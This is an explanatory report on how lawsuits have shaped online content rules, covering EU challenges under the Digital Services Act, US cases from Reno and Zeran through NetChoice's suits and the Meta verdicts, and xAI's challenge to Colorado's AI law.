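The *Plaumann* test makes that almost impossible. Plaumann's trade did not set it apart, because anyone could start importing clementines. Likewise, only a few dozen services are big enough for the DSA's heaviest duties, but any service could grow into that group, so the law does not single out its current members. NGOs find the test even harder to pass, because they usually object to a law's effect on all internet users, and the more people a law affects, the less it distinguishes any of them.

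Advocate General Francis Jacobs, an adviser to the Court, argued in 2002 that it should instead ask whether an act had a substantial adverse effect on the challenger. He pointed out that nobody has a right to make a national judge refer a question to the Court, and that some people would have to break a law before they could challenge it. The Court kept the old test, saying that national and EU courts together provided a complete system of remedies and that only the member states could change the conditions, by amending the treaty. The member states changed them in 2009, but only for non-legislative rules, so the old test still applies to direct challenges to the AI Act.

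There are two ways around it. One is for a company to wait until the Commission applies the law to it in a decision, and then argue that the decision is invalid because the law is invalid. If the company wins, the court annuls the decision and refuses to apply the law in that case. The law formally remains in place, though the Commission could hardly go on using it.

The other way is a preliminary reference. National judges cannot declare an EU law invalid themselves, so if they seriously doubt that it is valid, they must refer the question to the Court of Justice. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, sued in Ireland in 2006 over a directive that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's communications, and in 2014 the Court of Justice declared the whole directive invalid. The case took eight years, but it shows that EU judges are willing to strike down a law that intrudes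 badly enough on fundamental rights.

### Platforms against the DSA

The Commission designates a service as a very large online platform or search engine when it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The extra duties of these services include assessing and reducing the risks they pose to society, publishing a database of their advertisements, giving researchers access to data, and offering at least one recommender system (software that chooses what each user sees) that does not rely on profiling (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They also pay the Commission an annual fee for supervising them. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine.

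Zalando, a German online fashion shop, challenged its designation and lost in September 2025. It sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' part of the site counts as a platform. Zalando estimated that part's audience at about 30 million from the value of its sales, while the Commission counted all 83 million people who used the site. The General Court accepted the Commission's figure because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other sellers' products, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). A company that sells its own goods alongside other sellers' therefore has to collect data that could prove it is below the threshold. Zalando has appealed on six grounds, including that the court reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando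 appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

Amazon made a more ambitious argument, attacking the DSA provision that sets the user threshold rather than disputing that its shop met it. The Commission, the Council of the EU (which represents member governments) and BEUC, a European consumer federation, objected to the admissibility of the case, according to Global Freedom of Expression (2026), a project at Columbia University. The General Court rejected those objections and examined the provision. Amazon got EU legislation reviewed without passing the *Plaumann* test because it was challenging a decision addressed to itself.

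In the judgment of 19 November 2025, Amazon lost on every right it had invoked. The court accepted that the duties were costly and interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business. It also accepted that a recommender option without profiling might restrict how Amazon presents products, and that the advertising database and researchers' access interfered with confidentiality. But it found these restrictions justified by consumer protection and the need to prevent risks to society. It held that the legislature had "broad discretion" and had made no "manifest error" in treating large marketplaces as risky (Court of Justice of the European Union, *DSA*, 2025). Under such a lenient standard, a challenger needs much more than evidence that the law is expensive or badly targeted. Amazon has appealed to the Court of Justice, and the Commission has filed its own appeal.

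Amazon also failed to get a lasting suspension of its duties while its case continued. In September 2023 it won an interim order that let it delay publishing its advertising database. The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the order because a suspension might have delayed the DSA's objectives for years. Pornographic sites were refused similar orders. Platforms therefore have to obey the DSA while they litigate, whereas in India Kunal Kamra and other challengers got the government's fact-check unit suspended within a day.

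The adult site Stripchat continued its lawsuit after the Commission withdrew the site's designation in 2025. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) notes that the General Court found the company still had an interest in a ruling. An American judge would often dismiss such a case as pointless. Stripchat's owner lost on 14 October 2026. Article 19, a free speech organisation, had joined the case on the Commission's side. This is one of the few ways an NGO can take part in a direct challenge to EU legislation, though it can only support one of the parties and cannot start the case.

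### The supervisory fee

Meta and TikTok won a case under the DSA over the fees the Commission charged them for 2023. The Commission bases each fee partly on the number of users, which it had estimated by a common method using data from outside companies. It attached the method to the individual decisions setting each company's fee. On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled those decisions because the DSA required the Commission to set out such an essential method in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the Council can veto.

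The companies' victory changed little in practice. The court found no error in their obligation to pay, so it kept the annulled decisions in force until the Commission could adopt the method properly, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission may still use a common method, as the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, points out. The judges did not decide whether relying on outside data was fair, which *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) describes as one of the platforms' main complaints. Meta also objected that companies that make a loss pay nothing and leave others to cover their share.

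A Commission spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the Commission had 12 months to adopt the new rule. But that period begins only when the judgments become final, and the Commission has since appealed. By the end of March 2026 there were eleven fee cases in the EU courts, including the two appeals, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Six were about the fees for 2025, which totalled €54.8 million across all services. Every company had paid on time. The fees are small for firms of this size, so the companies are probably suing mainly to influence how the Commission calculates later fees, and perhaps to preserve their claims to a refund.

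If the Court of Justice agrees with the General Court, the platforms will still have to pay, but the Commission will have to put important technical methods into rules that elected politicians can reject, which would be a real check on its power.

### X's fine

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It found three breaches: X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were verified, its advertising database was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers' access to data. On 16 February 2026 Elon Musk, the AI company X.AI and X's companies filed challenges in the General Court, three in total according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. X hopes the litigation will set precedents on how the Commission conducts investigations and calculates penalties.

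The US Department of Justice asked in September 2026 to intervene on X's side, according to *X v. The European Commission*, a timeline by ADF, an American legal advocacy group that supports X. The case has thus become part of a diplomatic dispute over whether the DSA censors American companies. The breaches concern transparency more than what users may say. The Commission has not yet decided whether X broke the DSA's rules on illegal content and disinformation, so a court ruling on this fine may settle little about speech.

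X has already agreed to change some of what it is contesting. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for its advertising database and researchers' access to data, which datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* describes in detail. X promised better search filters and a faster database, which had been taking 200 seconds to respond. It will also give eligible researchers free access to public data and state in its terms that they may collect such data automatically. X could still get its money back if it wins in court, but researchers should have the data long before then. The litigation has not stopped the Commission from imposing larger penalties. That summer it fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million for failing to control the risk of illegal products.

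### A Dutch NGO enforces the DSA

NGOs, as well as the Commission, try to enforce the DSA against the largest platforms. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, objected that Facebook and Instagram kept switching users back to a profiled feed after they had chosen a chronological one. In April 2025, it and other NGOs complained to the Irish regulator that supervises Meta under the DSA. Talks with Meta also failed, and in September Bits of Freedom sued the company in Amsterdam, using a fast procedure because a parliamentary election was due on 29 October.

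On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled for the group. The DSA says that users must be able to choose between recommender systems at any time, and the judge held that this means little if the app resets the choice whenever someone restarts it or opens another section. The judge also found that having to choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to find, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

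Meta said the change would take six to twelve months. On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, so Dutch voters did not get the change in time. Meta introduced it on 6 January 2026, although about 4 percent of users did not get it until around mid-March. This was much faster than Meta had said was possible, and faster than most cases in Luxembourg.

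Meta then dropped its appeal against the finding that it had broken the DSA, but said it would contest the finding later in full proceedings. It continued to argue that the matter was not urgent, and lost on 10 March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million because the judges considered the lower amount too weak an incentive given Meta's finances. Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million and for all its legal costs, but was awarded less than €5,000 in costs.

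The ruling covers only users in the Netherlands, and no Dutch judge has referred the case to Luxembourg. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. It argues that the Commission and other regulators should handle such issues, not national courts. Fabbri thinks that argument is legally unsound, but Peers writes that the EU courts have not yet decided whether private parties can enforce the DSA alongside the authorities. Meta has a fair point about consistency, because courts in 27 countries could each order a different design for the same app. But the Commission had issued no detailed guidance on the provision, so without the suit Dutch users would probably still be losing their chosen feed.

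### A narrower safe harbour

Other lawsuits have reduced the protection that hosting services had relied on since 2000. In August 2018, someone posted a false advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, offering a woman's sexual services and using her photographs and phone number without her consent. Russmedia, which owned the marketplace, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. She sued and won €7,000. A higher court reversed the award, ruling that Russmedia was merely a host, and a third court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

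On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice held that Russmedia was itself responsible under the GDPR for personal data in its users' adverts, and that the safe harbour did not excuse it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025) sets out what a marketplace must do before it publishes an advert:

1. Identify whether the advert contains sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life.
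2. Check whether the advertiser is the person described.
3. If not, refuse the advert unless that person has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies.

The site must also try to prevent other websites from copying such adverts.

Techdirt's *EU's Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible To Run A User-Generated* (2025) argues that no site that hosts users' content can comply with the ruling. The judgment is narrower than that, because it concerns sensitive data in marketplace adverts. But the Court reasoned that the advert reached the public only because of the marketplace, and the same is true of a post on any social network. Woods (2025) records disagreement about how far the ruling extends. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Scarlet*, because a site cannot find the sensitive adverts without examining the others. Even removal within an hour came too late for the woman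 in the case, which shows why the Court wanted checks before publication. Those checks may require honest users to identify themselves before they can post.

Another ruling, on 16 June 2026, began with challenges to two French laws. Two companies that run pornographic websites objected to mandatory age checks, and Coyote System, which makes a navigation service for drivers, objected to a ban on passing on users' reports of certain roadside police checks. France's highest administrative court referred both cases to the Court of Justice, which held that member states may require age checks from sites based elsewhere in the EU if the measures are necessary and proportionate and the state follows the proper procedure. SCL's *CJEU clarifies limits of platform neutrality and cross-border regulation* focuses on another part of the judgment, which held that a service loses the safe harbour if its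 algorithms control the conditions under which it shares users' information, how it presents that information and in what order of priority.

In *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability Could Cause Collateral*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Schmon (2026) objects that almost every major platform ranks content in this way, and that if they all lost the safe harbour, they would have good reason to delete anything legally doubtful. The law firm Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* reads the judgment more narrowly. The Court distinguished control from "mere categorisation and indexation", and cited its earlier ruling that YouTube could recommend videos to suit a user's interests and still qualify as a host. National courts will have to decide whether a feed that ranks every post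 to keep people scrolling counts as control or as mere categorisation. Even if a platform loses the safe harbour, it is liable only if the claimant shows that it broke some other law.

A month later, on 16 July, the Court ruled that Google may also lose the protection when it reviews a YouTube creator's channel before entering a commercial partnership (Newman, 2026, *Google's commercial partnership review may void YouTube liability shield, ECJ says*). Both rulings interpreted the E-Commerce Directive, whose safe harbour the DSA has since replaced. In *The end of the hosting defence as we know it*, Linklaters, another law firm, doubts that the DSA protects platforms better, though platforms may argue that it does. Recital 18 of the DSA withholds the safe harbour from services whose "active role" gives them knowledge of, or control over, users' content. The legislature took that phrase from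 the Court's earlier judgments on hosting, so the Court can now give it a stricter meaning without an amendment to the DSA.

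## What have lawsuits done to US rules on online content?

American courts often block laws on online content before they take effect, and they have rejected most lawsuits that blame platforms for users' posts. Both practices date from 1997, when courts ruled on two parts of the Communications Decency Act. One ruling made it hard for Congress and the states to restrict lawful speech online, and the other protected platforms from most claims for damages over what their users post.

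### Two rulings in 1997

President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act on 8 February 1996. The Act made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material where minors could see it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the American Library Association and others sued. A three-judge court blocked enforcement, and the government appealed directly to the Supreme Court, as a provision in the Act allowed. The Supreme Court decided the case less than seventeen months after the signing.

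In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the Communications Decency Act suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. The Act did not define "indecent", and it covered private hobbyists as well as businesses. Speakers could escape conviction by checking ages, for instance with a credit card, but most non-commercial sites could not afford to. Filtering software on a family's computer would protect children without silencing anyone. The Court also refused to treat the internet like broadcasting, which the government may regulate more strictly. According to MTSU's article *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, online speech therefore got the same high level of protection as print.

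The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so the Court deleted the words "or indecent" from one provision and kept the ban on obscene messages. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor and Chief Justice William Rehnquist would have upheld slightly more of the Act, including its use against adults who knew that all their recipients were minors. O'Connor also thought that Congress might lawfully create "adult zones" online once websites could check ages reliably.

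Congress added Section 230 to the same Act because of an earlier lawsuit, and nobody in *Reno* challenged it. In 1995 a New York judge had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory posts, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling gave services an incentive not to moderate. Section 230 removed that incentive by barring anyone from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides.

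Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit showed how much Section 230 protected online services. In April 1995, days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran complained to AOL that day, but new posts kept appearing, and by the end of the month he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly and failing to screen for new ones.

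In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* (1997), Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 bars any claim over a publisher's ordinary decisions, such as whether to remove or change a post. The court rejected Zeran's argument that the section did not protect a service that knew about a defamatory post. EFF's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* quotes the court's concern that services facing liability for each message might severely restrict what people could post.

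The court could reasonably have decided otherwise. American defamation law distinguishes publishers from distributors, such as bookshops, which are liable only if they know or should know that what they are selling is defamatory. Section 230 mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors. *Zeran v. AOL* (1998), an article in the *Journal of Internet Law*, argued that the Fourth Circuit was therefore wrong to abolish distributors' liability as well, and Justice Clarence Thomas raised the same doubt in 2020. If Zeran had won, American platforms would have had to act on complaints, much as European hosts do. Section 230 instead protects a platform even if it ignores complaints, with exceptions for areas such as federal crimes and intellectual property.

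Zeran's defeat entrenched the rule he had challenged. The Supreme Court declined his appeal, and by 2010 courts across the country had consistently followed the Fourth Circuit's reading, according to *Fourth Circuit Augments Protections* (Carome, Jain and Coleman, 2010). Carome and Jain had been AOL's lawyers in Zeran's case, but few people dispute their description. In October 2022 the Supreme Court finally agreed to hear a case about Section 230, *Gonzalez v. Google*, but it decided the case the following May without interpreting the section.

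### Pornography and age checks

Congress responded to *Reno* with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which Clinton signed in October 1998. It covered only commercial web pages and defined the forbidden material more narrowly. The ACLU sued at once, and a judge in Philadelphia blocked the law in February 1999. The case then went back and forth between the courts for ten years.

- **June 2000:** The Third Circuit upheld the injunction. COPA judged material by "community standards", and because a website cannot choose which communities see it, the strictest town in America could have set the rule for everyone.
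- **May 2002:** The Supreme Court held that this reason was not enough on its own. It returned the case but kept the injunction in place.
- **March 2003:** The Third Circuit upheld the injunction again, on broader grounds.
- **June 2004:** The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four, because the government had not shown that COPA would work better than filters. It sent the case back for a trial.
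- **March 2007:** After the trial, the district court blocked the law permanently.
- **January 2009:** The Supreme Court refused to hear the government's last appeal, six months after the Third Circuit had rejected it.

COPA never took effect, but in 2023 Texas reused its definition almost word for word in a law called H.B. 1181. Texas changed most of the other provisions.

| | Communications Decency Act (1996) | COPA (1998) | Texas H.B. 1181 (2023) |
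|---|---|---|---|
| Material | "indecent" or "patently offensive" | "harmful to minors" | "sexual material harmful to minors" |
| Material of serious value | No exception | Exempt if it has "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value for minors" | Same exemption |
| Who must comply | Anyone online | Anyone publishing on the web "for commercial purposes" | Commercial sites "more than one-third of which" is such material |
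| Age checks | A defence to prosecution | A defence to prosecution | A duty: sites "shall use reasonable age verification methods" |
| Main penalty | Up to two years in prison | Up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine | Civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day |
| Outcome | Struck down in 1997 | Blocked from 1999 | Upheld in 2025 |

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, challenged the Texas law, but the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on 27 June 2025. In COPA's case the Court had applied strict scrutiny, which requires a government to use the least restrictive means that would work, so the existence of filters was enough to defeat the law. This time Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially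 more speech than necessary. Texas therefore did not have to prove that filters were less effective.

Thomas reasoned that a state may keep this material from minors, that it cannot do so without checking ages, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. He distinguished the two older federal laws as bans that offered age checks only as a defence. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that those laws and the Texas law burden adults in much the same way, by making them identify themselves to see speech they have a right to see. Kagan has the better reading of the precedents, since a site that wanted to avoid prosecution under COPA would have had to check ages too. But Thomas was right that circumstances had changed since 2004, when few children carried a device that could show them pornography anywhere and age-checking services were much cruder.

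*Paxton* gives some support to the Indian government's claim, in the Sahyog case, that American judges no longer follow *Reno*. But the Court did not overrule *Reno*, and *Paxton* concerns only material that minors have no right to see, which does not include most posts on social networks. In December 2025, six months after *Paxton*, a federal judge permanently blocked a Louisiana law that required age checks on social media. NetChoice, the trade association that brought the case, grouped the ruling with its earlier wins in Ohio and Arkansas.

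### NetChoice against the states

Nearly 20 states have passed laws on children's privacy and safety online since 2022, and Bloomberg Law's *Child Online Safety Laws* (2026) identifies NetChoice as the main driver of lawsuits over such laws. NetChoice's best-known case, *Moody*, was about politics and involved two state laws from 2021. Florida's law prohibited large platforms from banning political candidates, and Texas's prohibited them from removing posts because of the views they expressed. One federal appeals court blocked most of the Florida law, and another upheld the Texas law.

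On 1 July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside both rulings. Kagan's majority opinion said that a platform makes "expressive choices" when it selects and orders posts for a main feed, and that the First Amendment protects them much as it protects a newspaper editor's. But the Court also made NetChoice's preferred kind of lawsuit harder. In a facial challenge, a judge must now:

1. work out everything the law covers, including services that neither side has discussed;
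2. decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment;
3. compare them with the lawful applications, and strike down the whole law only if the unlawful ones substantially outweigh the rest.

NetChoice's *Litigation Center* lists *Moody* as a victory. EPIC, a privacy group that supports many of the state laws, says the Court "beat back this litigation strategy". Both are partly right, NetChoice about feeds and EPIC about facial challenges. The majority also left open the important question of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave and apply none of the platform's own standards.

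The new test soon affected a case about California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on how online services treat children and their data. A judge had blocked the whole law in September 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, kept the block only on provisions requiring companies to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. It sent the rest back because the judge had not carried out the analysis that *Moody* required. NetChoice amended its complaint and won a second injunction on 13 March 2025, according to NetChoice. Almost exactly a year later the Ninth Circuit overturned large parts of that order, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026). By then the law was more than three years old, and all four rulings had decided only whether it could be enforced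 before a final judgment.

Most of NetChoice's results are provisional and several have changed on appeal, so a single tally of its wins and losses would be misleading. Some recent results are clear successes. On 27 February 2026, a Virginia judge blocked a law limiting children to an hour of social media a day unless their parents agreed to more (Law360's *NetChoice v. Jason S. Miyares* follows the case). The Fifth Circuit kept the central requirement of Texas's SCOPE Act blocked. The Sixth Circuit set aside a ruling that had let Tennessee enforce its age checks.

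In other states, NetChoice has had mixed results or lost. On 18 June 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a case over its parental consent law, but the law remains on hold while NetChoice seeks Supreme Court review. Mississippi has been able to enforce its age-check law since August 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to block it, as Bloomberg Law's *Ups and Downs for Child Online Privacy Patchwork YTD* (2025) reports. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that order even though he thought the law was probably unconstitutional, because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured blocking it immediately.

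### Redrafting after a defeat

States that lose in court usually pass another version of the law. In Utah, the legislature did so before a court had ruled. NetChoice sued over the state's 2023 social media law in December 2023, the legislature repealed and replaced it within months, and a judge blocked the replacement in September 2024.

In 2023, Arkansas passed a law requiring social networks to check ages and get parents' consent before minors could open accounts. A judge struck it down in March 2025, and the legislature passed a revised version within weeks. The legislature also banned platforms from using algorithms or designs that could lead users to addiction, eating disorders or suicide. A judge blocked the algorithm law in December 2025, and another ruling blocked the revised age checks in April 2026, according to Law360's *NetChoice v. Griffin et al*. NetChoice, the plaintiff, called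 the revision cosmetic. Biometric Update's *NetChoice wins in Arkansas, but faces forever war against age assurance* predicts that the fight will continue, because public opinion in many countries is moving towards age limits.

Goldman (2025), in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, reviews challenges to a dozen state laws and blames legislators of both parties. Goldman, a law professor who calls the laws censorship, writes that only a handful of legislators oppose them. If that is even roughly right, losing in court does a legislator little harm, because the state pays its lawyers and the vote was popular. But redrafting sometimes works. Texas succeeded in regulating online pornography after Congress had failed twice, and California has made progress by regulating how a feed works instead of what it contains.

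### California's feeds and labels

In 2024 California passed SB 976, which bars platforms from giving minors a personalised feed without a parent's consent. NetChoice sued that November, citing *Reno* and the 2004 COPA ruling (NetChoice (2024)). Judge Edward Davila blocked a requirement that platforms publish figures on young users but refused to block the rule on feeds. According to *Federal Courts Recent Case* in the *Harvard Law Review*, the Ninth Circuit largely agreed with him in September 2025 but ordered him to block another provision, on settings that hide like counts and similar feedback from children.

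The appeals court also held that NetChoice could not argue on its members' behalf that the rule was invalid as applied to their feeds. Whether an algorithm expresses a company's views depends on how it works, so the company itself has to provide the evidence. This makes a trade association a less useful plaintiff. Meta, TikTok and Google each filed their own suit in November 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*). Meta (2025) relied heavily on *Moody*, saying that its feeds reflect its own values and policies about which speech deserves promotion.

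On 5 August 2026, Judge Davila denied all three companies' motions for a preliminary injunction (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). EPIC concludes that platforms are losing now that they must make specific factual claims about their feeds. That is true of this case, but NetChoice kept winning elsewhere against laws that limit access to social media as a whole.

California then passed a stricter law. From January 2027, platforms may not offer "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, to anyone under 16. Meta, Google and TikTok again filed separate suits in the first week of November 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Meta says the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech". Before the bill passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that it was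 broad enough to amount to a social media ban for teenagers. The platforms have a better argument here than they had against SB 976, because the new law, unlike SB 976, does not let parents consent.

NetChoice is challenging another California law, AB 56, which requires platforms to show young users a mental health warning starting on 1 January 2027. The label says that the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesperson on public health, has warned of an association between social media and significant mental health harms, and that nobody has proved social media safe for young users (MediaPost's *Gavin Newsom Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels*). NetChoice sued in October 2026, arguing that a state cannot force a company to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*).

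The dispute is about whether the California warning falls under an exception that lets American governments require businesses to give customers purely factual and uncontroversial information, such as a list of ingredients. Calvert (2026), in *The Right Not to Speak*, considers the warning subjective and probably unconstitutional, and complains that defending it will waste taxpayers' money. The California Attorney General, in *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026), describes Colorado's similar notices as "fact-based". California made its warning more defensible by attributing it to the Surgeon General, who did say this in 2023. But a true report of someone's opinion can still be controversial, and researchers disagree about how much harm social media causes.

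The courts may settle the point before California's label appears. A judge has blocked Colorado's law, and in May 2026 California joined a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general supporting Colorado's appeal. NetChoice (2026) sued Minnesota over its version in April. In November it sued New York, citing the Colorado ruling, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. NetChoice can use each win in the next state, but losing the Colorado appeal would weaken its cases in all the others.

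### Suing over the design

While states were losing many of these cases, injured users and state attorneys general found ways around Section 230, including suing over the design of the service. Section 230 protects a platform from liability as the publisher of other people's information, but a feature such as autoplay is the company's own work.

The leading precedent for suing a platform over its design is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men in Wisconsin died in 2017 when their car hit a tree, shortly after one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Their parents sued Snap for negligent design, saying the company knew that users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim to proceed because Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted, so the parents were not treating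 the company as a publisher.

This reasoning applies less clearly to a social media feed, because infinite scroll would hold nobody's attention without posts to scroll through. Platforms argue that this makes a claim about the feed a claim about content. Two judges handling large groups of these cases disagreed in 2023. In Los Angeles, Carolyn Kuhl let a negligence claim go ahead because the plaintiffs said the features harmed children whatever posts they saw. In the federal cases, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered each feature separately and held that Section 230 barred a claim over endless feeds, but not claims over weak parental controls or accounts that are hard to delete. Her approach fits *Lemmon* better, but it is awkward to present to a jury because a child experiences all the features together.

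A 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM brought the first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a verdict. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) gives the award as $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and both companies appealed in July. Meta says teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on a single app.

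Six million dollars is trivial for these companies, but KGM's case matters because it was the first of more than 20 "bellwether" trials, which help both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims might be worth. A jury's verdict does not bind any other court, but a ruling on the appeal could, and that ruling may decide whether Section 230 allows this kind of claim. Families have begun to make similar design claims against chatbot companies.

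Plaintiffs can also get around Section 230 by suing a platform over its own statements. New Mexico sued Meta under a 1970 state consumer protection law, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were. On 24 March 2026, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million (MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026)). In August a judge added $567 million and ordered changes to the apps, including better age checks, limits on how chatbots interact with children and a cap on the hours under-17s can spend on the apps. Meta said it would appeal (Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026)).

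Later that month Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had deliberately addicted children and collected data on under-13s without their parents' consent. The settlement came a week into a federal trial in Oakland at which Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. New Mexico then won a separate case over Meta's statements about privacy and content moderation. In September a jury found that the company had wilfully lied 26 times (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*), and in October a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion (Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

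| Case | Basis | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGM v. Meta and YouTube | Negligent design | $6 million | Jury verdict, March 2026; both companies have appealed |
| New Mexico v. Meta (child safety) | Misleading the public about safety | $942 million | Jury verdict in March and judge's order in August 2026; Meta said it would appeal |
| 47 states v. Meta | Addictive design, deception and children's data | About $17 billion | Proposed settlement, August 2026 |
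| New Mexico v. Meta (privacy) | False statements about privacy and moderation | $25 billion | Jury verdict in September and judge's order in October 2026 |

The last figure is for one small state and is larger than the settlement with 47 states, so an appeal court may well reduce it. Even the settlement equals only about a month of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025. The product changes may matter more to users. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) lists a hard daily time limit for children, no push notifications during school hours on weekdays, stronger age checks and parental controls, and limits on showing "like" counts.

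Some of these terms closely resemble laws that judges had blocked, including Virginia's daily limit and California's provision on like counts, which the Ninth Circuit stopped. Meta could accept such terms because a company may give up its own First Amendment objections in a settlement. The changes that the New Mexico judge ordered are more vulnerable, since Meta never agreed to them and can raise those objections on appeal. The settlement binds only Meta, so TikTok and YouTube can keep features that Instagram has to restrict. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, wants legislators to update the state's 1970 law and Congress to reconsider Section 230. He expects Meta to lobby against new rules at both levels.

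## Are AI laws already being rewritten by lawsuits?

On 14 May 2026 Colorado repealed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, five weeks after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. Colorado's politicians had been trying to change the law for two years, and most of the replacement text was public before xAI sued, so the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit caused the repeal.

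### Colorado's first AI law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that make "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, or are a substantial factor in them. Its main duties, outlined in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), fell on developers, which make the systems, and deployers, which use them. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of characteristics such as race. Developers also had to disclose how they had trained a system and its risks of discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments, and tell people when AI played a part in a decision about them.

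Polis signed the bill with "reservations", according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it, but lawmakers could not agree on how. In August 2025 they announced a deal, which lobbyists defeated within half a day, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). The legislature then postponed the law's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis set up a working group of business and consumer representatives, which negotiated largely in private and published a draft to replace the whole law on 17 March 2026.

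### The lawsuit

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April. Its main claim was that Colorado was compelling it to speak. The law exempted one kind of differential treatment, meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that developers would therefore have to separate the discrimination that Colorado disliked from the discrimination it favoured, and alter their models to match. Its chatbot, Grok, would have to adopt the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. xAI also argued that the law was vague, regulated business outside Colorado and violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

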